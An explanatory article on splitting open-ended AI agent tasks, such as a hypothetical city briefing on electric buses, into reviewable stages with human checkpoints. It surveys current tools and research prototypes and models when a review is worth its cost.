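# Staging open-ended AI work into intermediate deliverables with human checkpoints

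## What it means to stage open-ended work

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps by searching, running code and writing files. People now give agents work that used to go to an analyst, such as literature reviews, market studies and policy briefings. Staging this work means asking for something smaller before the finished document, such as a list of assumptions or an outline, then reading and correcting it before the agent continues. Publishers do much the same when they ask authors for an outline before a manuscript, as do engineers when they hold a project until its design passes review. Some commercial research agents already show a plan before they start searching.

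### Why the finished product resists checking

An open-ended task has many acceptable results and no easy test to separate the good ones from the bad. Writing a briefing is one example, because the person who asked for it can't check it by running tests, as a programmer can with a bug fix. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) contrasts "deep search", where the agent succeeds by finding one fact that anybody can verify, with deep research, where neither the route nor the acceptable answer is unique. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built a benchmark for deep research agents, the systems that plan, search many sources and write a long cited report. To have something to score against, they paired each request with an existing report, which they describe as one reasonable outcome among several.

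Checking an AI-written report claim by claim is slow, and even specialists make many mistakes. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that one report may contain hundreds of claims and that a hard claim can take hours to verify. In the study, PhD-level specialists checked claims from reports on questions in their own fields. The researchers had mixed in test claims whose status they already knew, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of the test claims were faulty by design, so even if the specialists got every sound one wrong, they must also have misjudged about a quarter of the faulty ones.

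Even if every sentence in a report passes the check, the reader still can't see the choices behind it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for one exchange-traded fund and the same six hypotheses. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the trend in trading volume spanned more than 10 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that spread came from one decision, whether to count volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same decision, the range was a quarter of a point or less. Both ways of counting are defensible, and someone reading a single report would have no reason to suspect there was an alternative. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) extends this concern to any open-ended question, because the answer rests on decisions about how to frame the question, what to assume and what to value that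 the reader usually doesn't see.

### A briefing on electric buses

In a hypothetical example, an American city asks an agent for a 20-page briefing on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. Electric buses cost more to buy but less to run, so the comparison depends on how many years they stay in service. The agent finds a figure of 12 years and uses it without mentioning it in the briefing.

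An agent looking up how long a bus lasts can easily find the figure of 12 years. The Federal Transit Administration requires operators to keep a large bus bought with federal money for at least 12 years or 500,000 miles. *Useful Life of Transit Buses and Vans* (Laver, Schneck and colleagues, 2007) found that the industry had come to treat this minimum as the bus's actual life and spoke of a "12-year bus", although operators retired such buses at 15.1 years on average. Smaller classes have minimums of 10, 7, 5 and 4 years, so an agent that read the wrong row could use an even lower figure. *Transit Asset Management*, a page from Tennessee's transportation department, gives 14 years as the federal default benchmark for a bus. Twelve years can be a reasonable assumption, and *Financial Analysis of Battery Electric Transit Buses* (Johnson, Nobler and colleagues, 2020) used it in a cost model.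 But it is wrong for this city, which keeps its buses for 15 years, as the fleet manager could have said immediately.

Suppose an electric bus with its charger costs $325,000 more than a diesel bus and saves $25,000 a year in fuel and maintenance. The savings total $300,000 over 12 years, which is $25,000 less than the extra cost, and $375,000 over 15 years, which is $50,000 more. (A real briefing would also have to account for discounting and battery replacement.) If the agent wrongly uses a service life of 12 years instead of 15 in the cost table, diesel ranks first among the options and the agent recommends that the council wait. The agent has made only one mistake, but it is hard to spot from the recommendation because all the later arithmetic is correct.

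Service life has this kind of effect in real cost studies too. *Total Cost of Ownership of Electric Buses in Europe* (2025) varied electricity price, discount rate and years of service by 20%, with years of service running from 12 to 18. Years of service changed the cost per kilometre most, and shortening them raised it more than lengthening them lowered it. Simply dividing the purchase price by the years of service would produce that pattern. A $900,000 bus costs $60,000 a year over 15 years, $75,000 over 12 and $50,000 over 18.

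### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the bus briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A part of the work that ends in something a person can review | Settling the assumptions before any costing |
| Intermediate deliverable | The reviewable product of a stage | The assumption list, outline, interim findings or draft |
| Checkpoint | A planned pause at which a person reviews an intermediate deliverable before the agent continues | The fleet manager reads the assumption list |
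| Gate | A checkpoint with a formal decision to continue, revise or stop | The transport director accepts the cost table or sends it back |
| End-only review | Letting the agent finish and reviewing only the final product | City staff see nothing until the 20 pages arrive |
| Error propagation | The carrying of an early mistake into later work that builds on it | The 12 years reach the table, the ranking and the recommendation |
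| Rework | Work done again because something it depended on was wrong | Recomputing the table and rewriting the recommendation for 15 years |
| Review overhead | The human time, waiting and interruption that checkpoints add | The agent sits idle over a weekend until the fleet manager is back |
| Shallow review | Approval of a deliverable without enough examination to find its serious faults | The fleet manager sees "12 years", thinks of the "12-year bus" and approves |

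### What each deliverable shows, and what it leaves hidden

In the assumption list, the agent states what it takes for granted about the question, the data and the reader. Catching the bus error takes the least effort at this stage. If one line reads "service life: 12 years (federal minimum)", the fleet manager can correct it in a minute, and there is nothing yet to redo.

But an assumption list has to include the important assumptions and show the reviewer which ones they are. Johnson and colleagues raised and lowered 33 inputs to their model by half. The purchase price of the electric buses shifted the project's net present value by about $3.2 million, while the electricity demand charges for fast chargers shifted it by less than $50,000. A plain list would give each of these one line, with nothing to show which matters more. Worse, an agent can list only the assumptions it has recognised.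 Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents carry out nearly 5,000 analyses of three fixed datasets and then catalogued the agents' choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from those analyses fell outside the researchers' fixed categories, and in at least one case such a choice changed the conclusion. An assumption list with standard headings could miss assumptions in the same way.

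An outline helps a reviewer find structural faults. The reviewer might notice that the briefing leaves out the option of replacing half the fleet, never tests how the answer changes with service life, or compares purchase prices where it should compare lifetime costs. Buyers in this field do tend to focus on purchase price. The European study cites an analysis of 451 Polish bus tenders in which purchase price carried about 60% of the weight. But the outline cannot show the 12-year figure, because a heading such as "Lifetime cost comparison" reads the same whatever number is beneath it.

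Interim findings are results reported with their evidence before the agent works them into a final argument. They make the number visible again, in a cost table column headed "total over 12 years". Diesel leads by only $25,000 a bus, a margin small enough that a reader might ask what would reverse it. Correcting the number at this stage means redoing the table but no chapters. People may also judge evidence better in this form. In the DeepFact study, specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they ruled on disputed verdicts after seeing the reasons for them. The agents that supplied those reasons also improved from round to round, so the format doesn't explain all of the gain. Interim findings still don't show the searches that found nothing, the evidence the agent discarded, or the weight it will give to cost against air quality in its recommendation.

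The draft lets the reviewer read the case as the council will read it. It is the first deliverable in which the reviewer can check whether the recommendation follows from the findings and whether "electric buses do not pay for themselves" overstates a gap of $25,000. But by this stage the service life may appear only in a note under a table, or not at all. Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, calls final documents "lossy projections" of the work behind them and argues that agent systems should keep assumptions, evidence maps and plans as versioned records that people can inspect and revise. If the fleet manager does catch the error in the draft, the city needs a new table, ranking and recommendation, and someone has to search 20 pages for every sentence based on the old ones.

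### Permissions, questions and logs

People often use "human in the loop" for all of this, and the phrase also covers some quite different arrangements.

One is permission for a single action. The agent asks a person before it sends an email, buys something or deletes a file, which guards against harm from the action itself. The city's agent might ask to email a bus manufacturer for a quotation, and the fleet manager might reasonably agree, without either of them considering the 12 years. Permission requests and work for review can appear on the same screen. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review layer that handles approval requests alongside plans and email drafts, but it attributes the benefit to users being able to make local corrections to what they are reviewing, not simply to the pause.

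An agent usually asks clarifying questions before work starts, such as whether the city wants to count the cost of new depots. A good question can prevent a lot of wasted work, but the agent has to know that it is unsure. An agent that has assumed 12 years without saying so won't ask about it. The same limit applies in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, which lets agents ask questions during planning, research and writing, because the guidance an agent receives depends on what it asks. When there is a deliverable to review, the reviewer can object to something the agent never doubted. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow that separates questions from reviews. The agent asks about an unresolved choice with real consequences before doing the work that depends on it, and separate reviews of results and adjustments come later, before the agent reports.

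Finally, a person can watch the agent's activity log. The log might record that the agent opened a federal web page at 10:42. It would not show that the agent mistook a legal minimum for a working life, unless the agent wrote that down. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found that some link each step to a screenshot while others only play the screenshots back. In their preliminary study with eight people, six said they were still unsure when to check, even with the ability to take control of the agent's screen. A person watching a log has to decide when to look and what to look for, while a checkpoint sets the time and narrows what to look for.

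### The dispute, and a limit

The bus error shows why staging is useful. Correcting it takes a minute if someone catches it in the assumption list, but days if they catch it in the draft. If nobody catches it, the city may keep buying diesel. Seven of the eight participants in Zhou and colleagues' study disliked checking only at the end, and one complained of time wasted on a result far from what they had wanted.

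Another of the eight said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step, which is roughly the argument against staging. Four checkpoints interrupt the fleet manager's week four times, and the agent sits idle while it waits for each review. They also make the work less flexible, since people are slow to abandon an outline they have approved, even when the search turns up something that ought to change it. The more serious objection is that the reviews may be shallow. A busy manager who approves the list, the outline, the findings and the draft without reading them closely has spent time and caught nothing. The 12 years are still there, and the four approvals make the next reader less likely to question them. Much of the disagreement is about whether the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, and whether they will look closely enough to use it.

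Careful reviewers would not settle everything either. Bertran and colleagues had a separate AI auditor screen every analysis for sound method, and 3,303 of 4,946 passed. On one question, about television news and political views, the analyses that passed still differed on the direction of the effect. An AI auditor surely lets some bad work through, but the researchers could trace the differences to ordinary choices, such as how many control variables to include. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written peer review by AI barely changed how much the agents disagreed. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the disagreement, largely because the agents imitated them. Agreement after a review is therefore weak evidence that the agreed answer is right.

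A series of reviews can also miss a requirement that is absent from every deliverable. *Interlock* (2026) instructs its reviewing model to go back to the original specification and look for obligations missing from both the plan and every stage's output. Suppose the council had asked what electric buses would mean for the night routes, and the agent lost that request before it wrote the outline. The outline, findings and draft would all agree with one another, so somebody would have to reread the original request to notice the omission.

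Even if the service life and the sums are right and the night routes are back in, the council still has to decide whether to buy the buses. That depends on electricity prices over the next 15 years and on how much the city will pay for cleaner air. The reviewers can make sure the briefing is open about both, but they cannot look up either one.

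## How current systems divide the work and present it for review

The fleet manager can correct the 12-year figure for the buses only if the agent shows it before using it in later work. Current systems differ in what they show and in whether the agent waits for an answer or continues until someone interrupts. Nearly all show a plan. A list of assumptions would expose the error sooner, but it is less common, and the closest equivalents are in coding tools.

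### Assumptions

Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, begins a new feature with a file of requirements, each with criteria for accepting the finished work. For bug fixes, Kiro's *Specs* describes a file that separates current, expected and unchanged behaviour. Writing down what must stay unchanged can reveal assumptions that nobody had mentioned. A city considering electric buses could also use an "unchanged" heading. Its briefing probably assumes that routes, timetables and depots will stay as they are, but the new buses could force a change to any of them.

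GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* for Spec Kit, its open-source toolkit for directing coding agents, recommends using the "clarify" command to remove ambiguity from the requirements before planning. Research agents tend to do this in conversation. ChatGPT may ask about the user's goals before it starts, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, suggests telling the agent in advance how to treat missing data, for example to state that a figure is unavailable instead of estimating it. The city could tell its agent to report if it finds no service life for the city's own buses, instead of using a national figure.

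A reviewer can do more with an assumption list than correct a value. The fleet manager might change 12 years to 15, add a limit on the depot's power supply that the agent didn't know about, or ask for a range because nobody is sure. After a correction, the agent must use 15 in every later calculation, even if another search turns up 12. The power limit may rule out some options altogether, and a range requires the agent to compute the cost table at least twice.

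Even a careful list is incomplete at the start, because the agent makes some assumptions only when it reaches the work that needs them. It may not decide whether to discount future savings until it builds the cost table. It then has to add that assumption to the list, and the fleet manager's earlier approval doesn't cover it.

### Plans and outlines

Google's Deep Research shows users a plan of what the agent will do, rather than an outline of what the document will contain. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, users enter a question, Gemini produces a research plan, and they can click "Edit plan" before they click "Start research". Users edit the plan by describing the change they want, such as an extra topic, as Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* explains. Once the research starts, they can leave the chat, and Gemini notifies them when the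 report is ready, usually after five to ten minutes.

Developers who build on Google's agent get the same kind of review only if they turn on the "collaborative planning" setting. With it on, the first request returns a plan instead of a report. The user can send the plan back with changes as many times as needed, and a final request with the setting off approves the plan and starts the research. Google recommends this for complex questions. It expects most runs to finish within 20 minutes and estimates that a typical run makes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3, so a bad plan mostly wastes the time of whoever reads the report.

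OpenAI's product allows changes later in the process. Users can edit the proposed plan, follow the agent's progress and interrupt it to change its focus or the sources it may use. OpenAI announced the editable plan and mid-run changes in *Updates to deep research*, its release note of 10 February 2026. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) is therefore out of date in recording OpenAI's agent as allowing no intervention before or during the research. OpenAI's user guide, *Deep research*, advises people to watch the running plan and step in to clarify or narrow the request, so this kind of review depends on someone following the run.

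Neither company's plan review would necessarily reveal the 12-year service life in the bus briefing, since a plan can omit that figure as easily as an outline can. A specific step, such as "take bus service life from the federal transit website", would help. It doesn't give the figure, but it names the source, and the fleet manager knows that the city has better records of its own.

Some research prototypes would let the fleet manager take over that step. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside an ordinary document. A researcher calls the agent, which proposes a list of steps. The researcher edits the steps as text and assigns each one to the agent or to themselves. They can then run the plan one step at a time, like the blocks of code in a computational notebook. The agent's output appears in a sidebar, where the researcher can edit it, for example by adding a relevant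 paper that the agent missed. At some steps the agent asks for guidance. After seeing the results, the researcher can rerun a step or change the rest of the plan.

The design followed interviews with nine PhD students, who wanted help finding and understanding literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. Assigning a step to a person also means there is no agent output to review for that step. If the fleet manager is responsible for "establish how long our buses last," the agent never supplies that number, so nobody has to catch an agent's error in it.

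ResearStudio keeps its plan in a file called TODO.md, which both the user and the agent can edit. One model, the planner, writes the tasks. A second, the executor, carries out the first unfinished task using tools such as search and a code runner. The planner reads the result, updates the file and passes control back to the executor. The user can pause this loop at any point, and the server holds back all calls to the models until the user resumes. During a pause, the user can change the plan, correct a script or run a command.

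ResearStudio also lets users edit or discard the text and tables it extracts from documents before the agent continues, and accept or reject individual search results. If a user changes a file, the server updates the shared workspace and notifies the executor. A file viewer shows successive changes, and the user can restore an earlier version or start a separate branch from it.

If the planner revises the file after every task, the plan may differ a good deal by the tenth task from the one the user read at the start. Showing the changes helps only if the user looks at them, so the agent would do better to stop when it drops a step that someone has approved.

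Yang and Weng tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. The system averaged 70.91% on the validation set, slightly ahead of the next system in their comparison at 69.70%. They take the results to show that collaboration enhances capability, but they ran every test without human intervention. The results suggest only that an agent can perform well in a design that lets people step in.

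*AgentClick* takes a simpler approach, closer to a checkpoint. The agent, which normally runs in a text terminal, sends its proposed plan to a small local server and waits. The server displays each step as a card in a browser, where the user can edit, reorder or remove the cards. In one demonstration, a coding agent in the terminal had asked which software framework to use for training an image classifier, without showing any of the later steps. When the user saw the whole plan on cards, they added requirements to save the model every ten rounds of training and to keep the processor busy. The agent then carried out the revised plan. This is only a demonstration, but seeing the later steps could plausibly help users think of more requirements.

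Editing a plan can also break it. If the fleet manager deletes "collect depot costs" because another department is handling them, the later step "calculate total costs" loses one of its inputs. The agent should point that out before it starts, rather than quietly estimating the missing costs or counting them as zero.

### Interim findings

Once the agent has results, the reviewer needs to know where each one came from. In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of research agents and watched them work. One complained that the agent sometimes drifted in an unexpected direction, with no way to correct it. Another found it laborious to trace a conclusion in the finished report back to its supporting passage.

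Their system stores each piece of information separately, whether it is a user's message, a list of search results, a web page or something the agent worked out from the others. It links each piece to the action that produced it, and groups the actions into sessions so that the user can follow overall progress. The interface has three linked views: a chat shows the actions in order, a graph shows how they depended on one another, and cards show the content. A user can trace a conclusion back to its evidence by selecting it, or interrupt the agent and give it a new instruction.

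The fleet manager could trace "$300,000 saved over the life of the bus" back to a multiplication by 12, and from there to a federal page about minimum service life. The mistake is much easier to recognise with that page in view. But the fleet manager would first need a reason to suspect that figure rather than any of the fifty others in the table.

In data analysis, an agent may pursue several lines of inquiry at once, which makes its work harder to follow. For *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with three researchers for about six months. They display the analysis as a storyline running from left to right. Each line of inquiry starts with a plan, followed by individual findings and then a summary. Each finding is linked to the code, charts and other output behind it. The dataset's columns run through the display like characters in a plot, so an analyst can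 see which findings rest on the same data.

The analyst can apply "Focus", "Ignore" or "Elaborate" to a displayed summary, finding or data column to change the direction of the analysis. Other controls let the analyst create, launch, pause, modify or terminate a particular line of inquiry. Liu and colleagues point out that a change of direction can make work in progress obsolete. If the fleet manager tells the agent to ignore a column of repair costs because half the entries are missing, any analysis running on that column should stop, and so should anything waiting for its results.

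Displays like these also reveal some omissions. AdaLens has a panel showing which columns and which types of finding the analysis has covered, so the fleet manager might notice that the agent never looked at mileage. The panel can't show what is missing from the dataset itself, such as the buses the city sold early.

InterDeepResearch lets people step in at any time, and Liu and colleagues designed AdaLens as an alternative to discrete checkpoints. Both suit an analyst who keeps the analysis open on a second screen. The fleet manager, who has a depot to run, would probably get more from an agent that stops when the cost table is ready. An agent can combine the two approaches by stopping at the table and letting the reviewer use the links to check any figures that look odd.

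### Drafts

AgentClick lets users review drafts paragraph by paragraph. In its email tool, the user can edit a paragraph, delete it, or ask for a rewrite and give a reason. The agent sends nothing until the user confirms. The system can save the reason in a memory file for future use. In one demonstration, the user asked for a lighter tone with emoji, and the agent's next reply had both without a reminder.

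This works well for tone but could introduce errors when the correction is about a fact. If the fleet manager corrects a paragraph with the reason "our buses last 15 years" and the system saves that as a preference, the agent may apply 15 years to the city's minibuses in the next briefing. The correction belongs in this project's assumption list, with a note of which vehicles it covers.

The commercial products give users some help checking a finished report. OpenAI's includes a section on the sources used and a history of how the research progressed. Google's lets the user ask for clarification or more detail on a section without restarting the research.

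An edit to a draft can be harder for the agent to interpret than an edit to a plan. If the transport director changes "do not pay for themselves" to "do not quite pay for themselves", the agent can leave everything else alone. But if the director changes "12 years" to "15 years" in a note under a table, the agent has to recognise that the new number affects the table, the ranking and the recommendation. If it treats the edit as a change of wording, it will produce a briefing that contradicts itself. When the agent can't tell whether an edit changes the facts or only the wording, it should ask.

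### From requirements to design to tasks

Coding tools have gone furthest in using each approved document to produce the next. With Spec Kit, the developer describes the goals and how people will use the software, and the agent drafts a detailed specification. The developer then gives the technical direction and constraints, and the agent writes a plan. The agent breaks the specification and plan into small tasks that the developer can check separately before it writes any code. According to GitHub, each phase produces a text file that the next one uses. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Open Sources Kit for Spec-Driven AI Development* (2025) reports the rule that developers must validate each phase before starting the next. In the version that GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced, developers start the next phase by typing a command ("/plan" after the specification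 and "/tasks" after the plan), which they can do without having read the last file.

For production software or anything ambiguous, GitHub recommends extra checks. One tests the quality of the requirements before planning. Another, "analyze", compares the specification, plan and tasks for consistency, and GitHub advises running it before any coding, while the plan and tasks are still easy to change. A comparable check on the bus briefing would flag a mismatch if the outline included a section on depots but the findings had nothing about them. It wouldn't flag the 12-year figure if every document used it.

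Kiro follows a similar path from requirements to design to a list of tasks. It works out which tasks depend on others and runs the independent ones at the same time, in successive waves. Kiro's *From chat to specs* presents the documents as natural pauses when people can change direction before the team builds anything. For features that developers understand well, Kiro also offers a "Quick Spec" that generates all three documents in one pass with no approvals. GitHub likewise lists a shorter route for smaller features, without the extra checks.

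Developers can also test the finished code, so a mistake in the requirements that gets past every approval may still come to light.

### When someone changes an approved deliverable

People will change their minds after approving something, and Kiro's *Requirements First* calls this an expected part of the process. The user edits the requirements file, then clicks "Refine" in the design file, and Kiro updates the design and the tasks to match. Kiro's *Best Practices* adds a step, "Update tasks", which creates tasks for the new requirements. The order matters because each document depends on the one before it. Until the user clicks "Refine", the design still describes the old feature.

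Josh and Seth Rosen propose a more general method, in which the system tracks how intermediate products depend on each other. It stores each product as a record with its own identity and version, a role (such as evidence or decision criteria), and a scope that defines where it applies. Each record also lists the earlier records that went into it and shows whether it is current. When someone replaces a record, the system marks the old version as superseded. It then marks all records built directly or indirectly on that version as out of date and has the agent rebuild them. Other records stay as they are.

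Suppose the fleet manager corrects the service life after the agent has finished a first draft. The records might change like this:

| Record | What the agent built it from | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum: 12 years | Federal web page | Still current, because the rule hasn't changed |
| Service life: 12 years | Federal minimum | Superseded by 15 years, on the fleet manager's authority |
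| Purchase prices | Manufacturers' quotations | Still current |
| Cost table | Service life, prices, running costs | Out of date; the agent recalculates it |
| Ranking | Cost table | Out of date; electric moves ahead of diesel |
| Recommendation | Ranking, air-quality evidence | Out of date; the agent reconsiders it |
| Draft | Outline, findings, recommendation | Out of date wherever it relies on the old ranking |

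The Rosens separate updates that replace earlier information from those that only add to it. The 15-year figure replaces the 12-year one. If both stayed current, the cost table could use one and the draft the other. A new study of the depot's power supply would join the existing evidence. Sometimes two versions should remain in use, for instance if the council wants to see results for both 12 and 15 years, and the system then needs to label them as separate scenarios. If the fleet manager says 15 and the finance office says 14 for the same scenario, the system should report the conflict and not pick one.

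How finely to divide the records is a matter of judgement. If the whole assumption list is one record, correcting the service life marks as out of date everything that used any of the assumptions, even sections unrelated to bus age. If every sentence is its own record, there are too many to track. The Rosens suggest giving something its own record when people are likely to review, change or reuse it. People are likely to do all three with the service life, but none of them with a passing remark about the history of the bus fleet.

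The method also depends on the agent recording its dependencies correctly. The air-quality section might include the tonnes of carbon dioxide that an electric bus avoids over the same 12-year service life. If the agent didn't record that dependency, the system would leave the figure unchanged. Searching the draft for "12" would be a crude but useful second check, though it would miss a total that doesn't show the 12.

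Rebuilding may also erase people's work, such as the hour the transport director spent rewriting the recommendation. The agent could store the director's edits separately, reapply those that still make sense, and flag any that relied on the old ranking. The director's approval of a cost table with diesel ranked first also shouldn't carry over to a table with electric ranked first.

The Rosens present this as a design and claim that it makes work easier to inspect and revise, but they don't claim that it makes the models smarter. A small team could get part of the benefit from a shared spreadsheet listing each assumption, the source of its figure and the sections that use it.

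### A checkpoint packet for the bus briefing

When the agent stops for a review, it has to send the reviewer something short enough to read and specific enough to answer. Suppose it has rebuilt the cost table with 15 years and now wants the transport director's approval before it writes the draft. It could send this:

| Part | What the transport director reads |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Continue to the draft with this cost table, change an assumption and recalculate, or stop. Please reply by Thursday. |
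| Current result | Over its life, an electric bus costs $50,000 less than a diesel bus. |
| Assumptions that would change the answer | Buses last 15 years; below 13, diesel is cheaper. Each electric bus saves $25,000 a year; below about $21,700, diesel is cheaper. Future savings count in full; at a discount rate of 2% a year, diesel is cheaper by just under $4,000. No battery replacement; one costing more than $50,000 would make diesel cheaper. |
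| Evidence | The cost table, the city's retirement records, two manufacturers' quotations, and another operator's fuel and maintenance accounts, each with a link to the relevant page. |
| The agent's doubts | The savings come from a city with milder winters. There is no price yet for a replacement battery. The council asked about night routes, and there is no evidence yet that one charge lasts a full night's service. |
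| What approval means | The agent will write 20 pages with electric ranked first. Changing one of these assumptions later means redoing the table, the ranking and parts of the draft. Approval doesn't commit the city to buying anything, or mean that the director has checked the sources. |

The assumptions row deserves the most attention. Correcting the service life put electric buses $50,000 ahead, but a discount rate of only 2% puts diesel back in front if each year's saving is counted at the end of the year. A director who saw only the corrected table might reasonably think the matter was settled. With the packet, the obvious next step is to ask the finance office which rate the city uses and to get a battery price before anyone writes a recommendation. The fleet manager could not have answered the discount rate question, so the agent also needs to know who is responsible for each assumption.

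The agent chooses what goes into the packet and can leave out what matters most, so the director should be able to open the full assumption list and the council's original request from the same screen.

If Thursday passes without a reply, the agent should keep waiting or send a reminder. Meanwhile, it could look for battery prices, which the briefing will need whatever the director decides. But it shouldn't take silence as approval and start on the draft, because anyone who reads the draft would assume the director had accepted the table.

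## When a checkpoint pays: the arithmetic of errors and review

Even if the transport director answers every packet by the deadline, each answer takes city staff time, and the agent waits for it. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the agent makes serious errors, how many of them the reviewers catch, and how much work each catch saves. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

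### Four reviews or one

Suppose the bus briefing has four stages (assumption list, outline, findings and draft) and each has a 90% chance of adding no serious error. Without review, the chance of a briefing with no serious errors is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

If a reviewer catches 70% of the new errors at each stage and the agent repairs them, 3% of stages keep an error, and the chance of a sound briefing after four stages is 0.97⁴, or 89%. If the reviewer skims and catches 20%, then 8% of stages keep an error, and the chance is 0.92⁴, or 72%, only six percentage points higher than with no review.

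One careful review at the end does about as well as four careful reviews, one after each stage. If the final reviewer catches 70% of flawed briefings and the agent then fixes every error in them, 90% of all briefings end up sound. Stage reviewers would have to catch about 73% of errors to match that. Their rate has to be higher because about one briefing in 20 has errors in more than one stage, and they have to catch each error separately.

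So splitting up the review makes the briefing more reliable only if errors are easier to see in the parts than in the whole. The 12-year service life is probably easier to spot in a list of assumptions than in a long draft. If errors like this were so hard to spot in the draft that an end reviewer caught only half of flawed briefings, stage reviewers would need to catch just 54% of errors to do equally well. Other faults, such as a recommendation that contradicts a table six pages earlier, are easier to see in the finished document.

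Staging saves rework more dependably. When a stage reviewer catches an error, the agent redoes one stage, so it redoes an average of 0.28 stages per briefing (four stages, a 10% error rate and a 70% catch rate). When an end reviewer traces an error back to the assumption list, the agent has to redo all four stages because it built the other three on that list. With end-only review, the agent redoes an average of 0.63 stages per briefing, taking into account where the first error might occur. Staging therefore saves about 0.35 of a stage but adds three reviews. If a stage takes eight hours, each extra review must take less than an hour for the saved rework alone to justify it. But four short reviews may take no longer in total than one long one, in which case staging adds only interruptions and waiting.

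| Review | Catch rate | Sound briefings | Stages redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 0 |
| Four checkpoints, careful | 70% of new errors | 89% | 0.28 |
| Four checkpoints, shallow | 20% of new errors | 72% | 0.08 |
| End only | 70% of flawed briefings | 90% | 0.63 |
| Three checkpoints, then a full read of the draft | 70% each time | 95% | 0.46 |

The last row looks like a sensible compromise. The fourth reviewer reads the entire briefing instead of just the new material, and so can catch errors the first three missed. But the 95% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that an error one reviewer has already missed is no harder to catch than a new one.

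These figures are illustrative. They assume that errors in different stages are independent, that any one of them spoils the briefing, and that a single repair pass fixes whatever the reviewer found without adding new errors. They also assume that reviewers never reject sound work, but in open-ended work they surely will, because a reviewer may prefer a different defensible choice. If stage reviewers wrongly sent back 10% of sound stages, the agent would redo another 0.36 stages per briefing, more than it redoes for real errors. An end reviewer would raise false alarms too, but at one review instead of four.

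By the same reasoning, a rough test for any single checkpoint is to multiply the chance of a new error by the chance of catching it and by the work that catching it now would save. If an error in the assumption list would later cause the city 24 hours of rework, a review that catches 70% of errors saves 1.7 hours on average, and one that catches 20% saves about half an hour. The fleet manager can read the list in a few minutes, so the checkpoint is worthwhile in both cases. A two-hour meeting to approve the outline would need a better justification than preventing rework.

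### Choosing where to stop

In the calculation above, the agent stops after every stage, whether or not that is the best place to stop. Zhou and colleagues built a model for choosing the stopping points, based on a pattern they saw when they watched eight people supervise agents. The person checks whether the latest result looks right. If it doesn't, they go back to the last point they approved and inspect each step until they find the first wrong one. They tell the agent what to change, and the agent redoes everything from that step on.

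Each of these activities takes time, and each step has its own probability of being right. Once one step is wrong, the model counts every later step as wrong too. Suppose the person has approved everything up to step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time still to spend is:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error is at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

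V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) for any j after i, which is the expected time if the person places every later checkpoint as well as possible. V is zero after the last step has passed its check. The first term is the time for the check, which the person always has to make. The second covers the case where there are no errors and the agent continues from j. The sum covers each place the first error could be, adding the time to find the error, explain it and redo the work to the expected time to continue from the last good step. The agent's first run through the steps is left out because it takes the same time under every schedule.

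Solving this forwards would be awkward, since the value of stopping now depends on the best stopping points later. Zhou and colleagues therefore start at the end, where there is always a check, and work backwards. Their example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every activity costs one unit of time. (Their solver leaves out the time for explaining corrections, because every error needs one wherever the checkpoints are.)

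With only step 5 left, the agent runs it and the person checks, at a cost of 1. There is a 15% chance that it is wrong, which costs one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and the person is then back where they started. So V = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V), which gives 1.53. With steps 4 and 5 left, there is a choice. Checking after each step costs 3.06 on average, while running both and then checking costs 2.39, so it is better to wait. Continuing back to the beginning gives the full schedule:

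| Next step to run | Chance it is right | Best next checkpoint | Expected time from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 85% | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 3 | 90% | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 70% | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 1 | 70% | After step 2 | 7.51 |

(The paper calls these starting points states 1, 2 and 3. The recursion reproduces its answers if each number means the next step to run.)

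If all goes well, the person checks once after the two unreliable steps and once at the end. The row for step 2 applies only if the first check finds that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong. The agent then redoes step 2 and goes on to step 3 before the person checks again. In the same units, checking after every step would total 8.96 and checking only at the end would total 9.68, so on these numbers too many checkpoints are nearly as wasteful as too few.

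Zhou and colleagues also varied the inputs in a simulated 16-step image-editing task. When each step was 70% reliable or worse, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly once reliability passed 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end was best. When four middle steps were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered there. Checks were farther apart when confirming took longer, or when diagnosing or redoing was faster. In a trial with 48 people, schedules from the model cut completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end.

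### What changes when the work is open-ended

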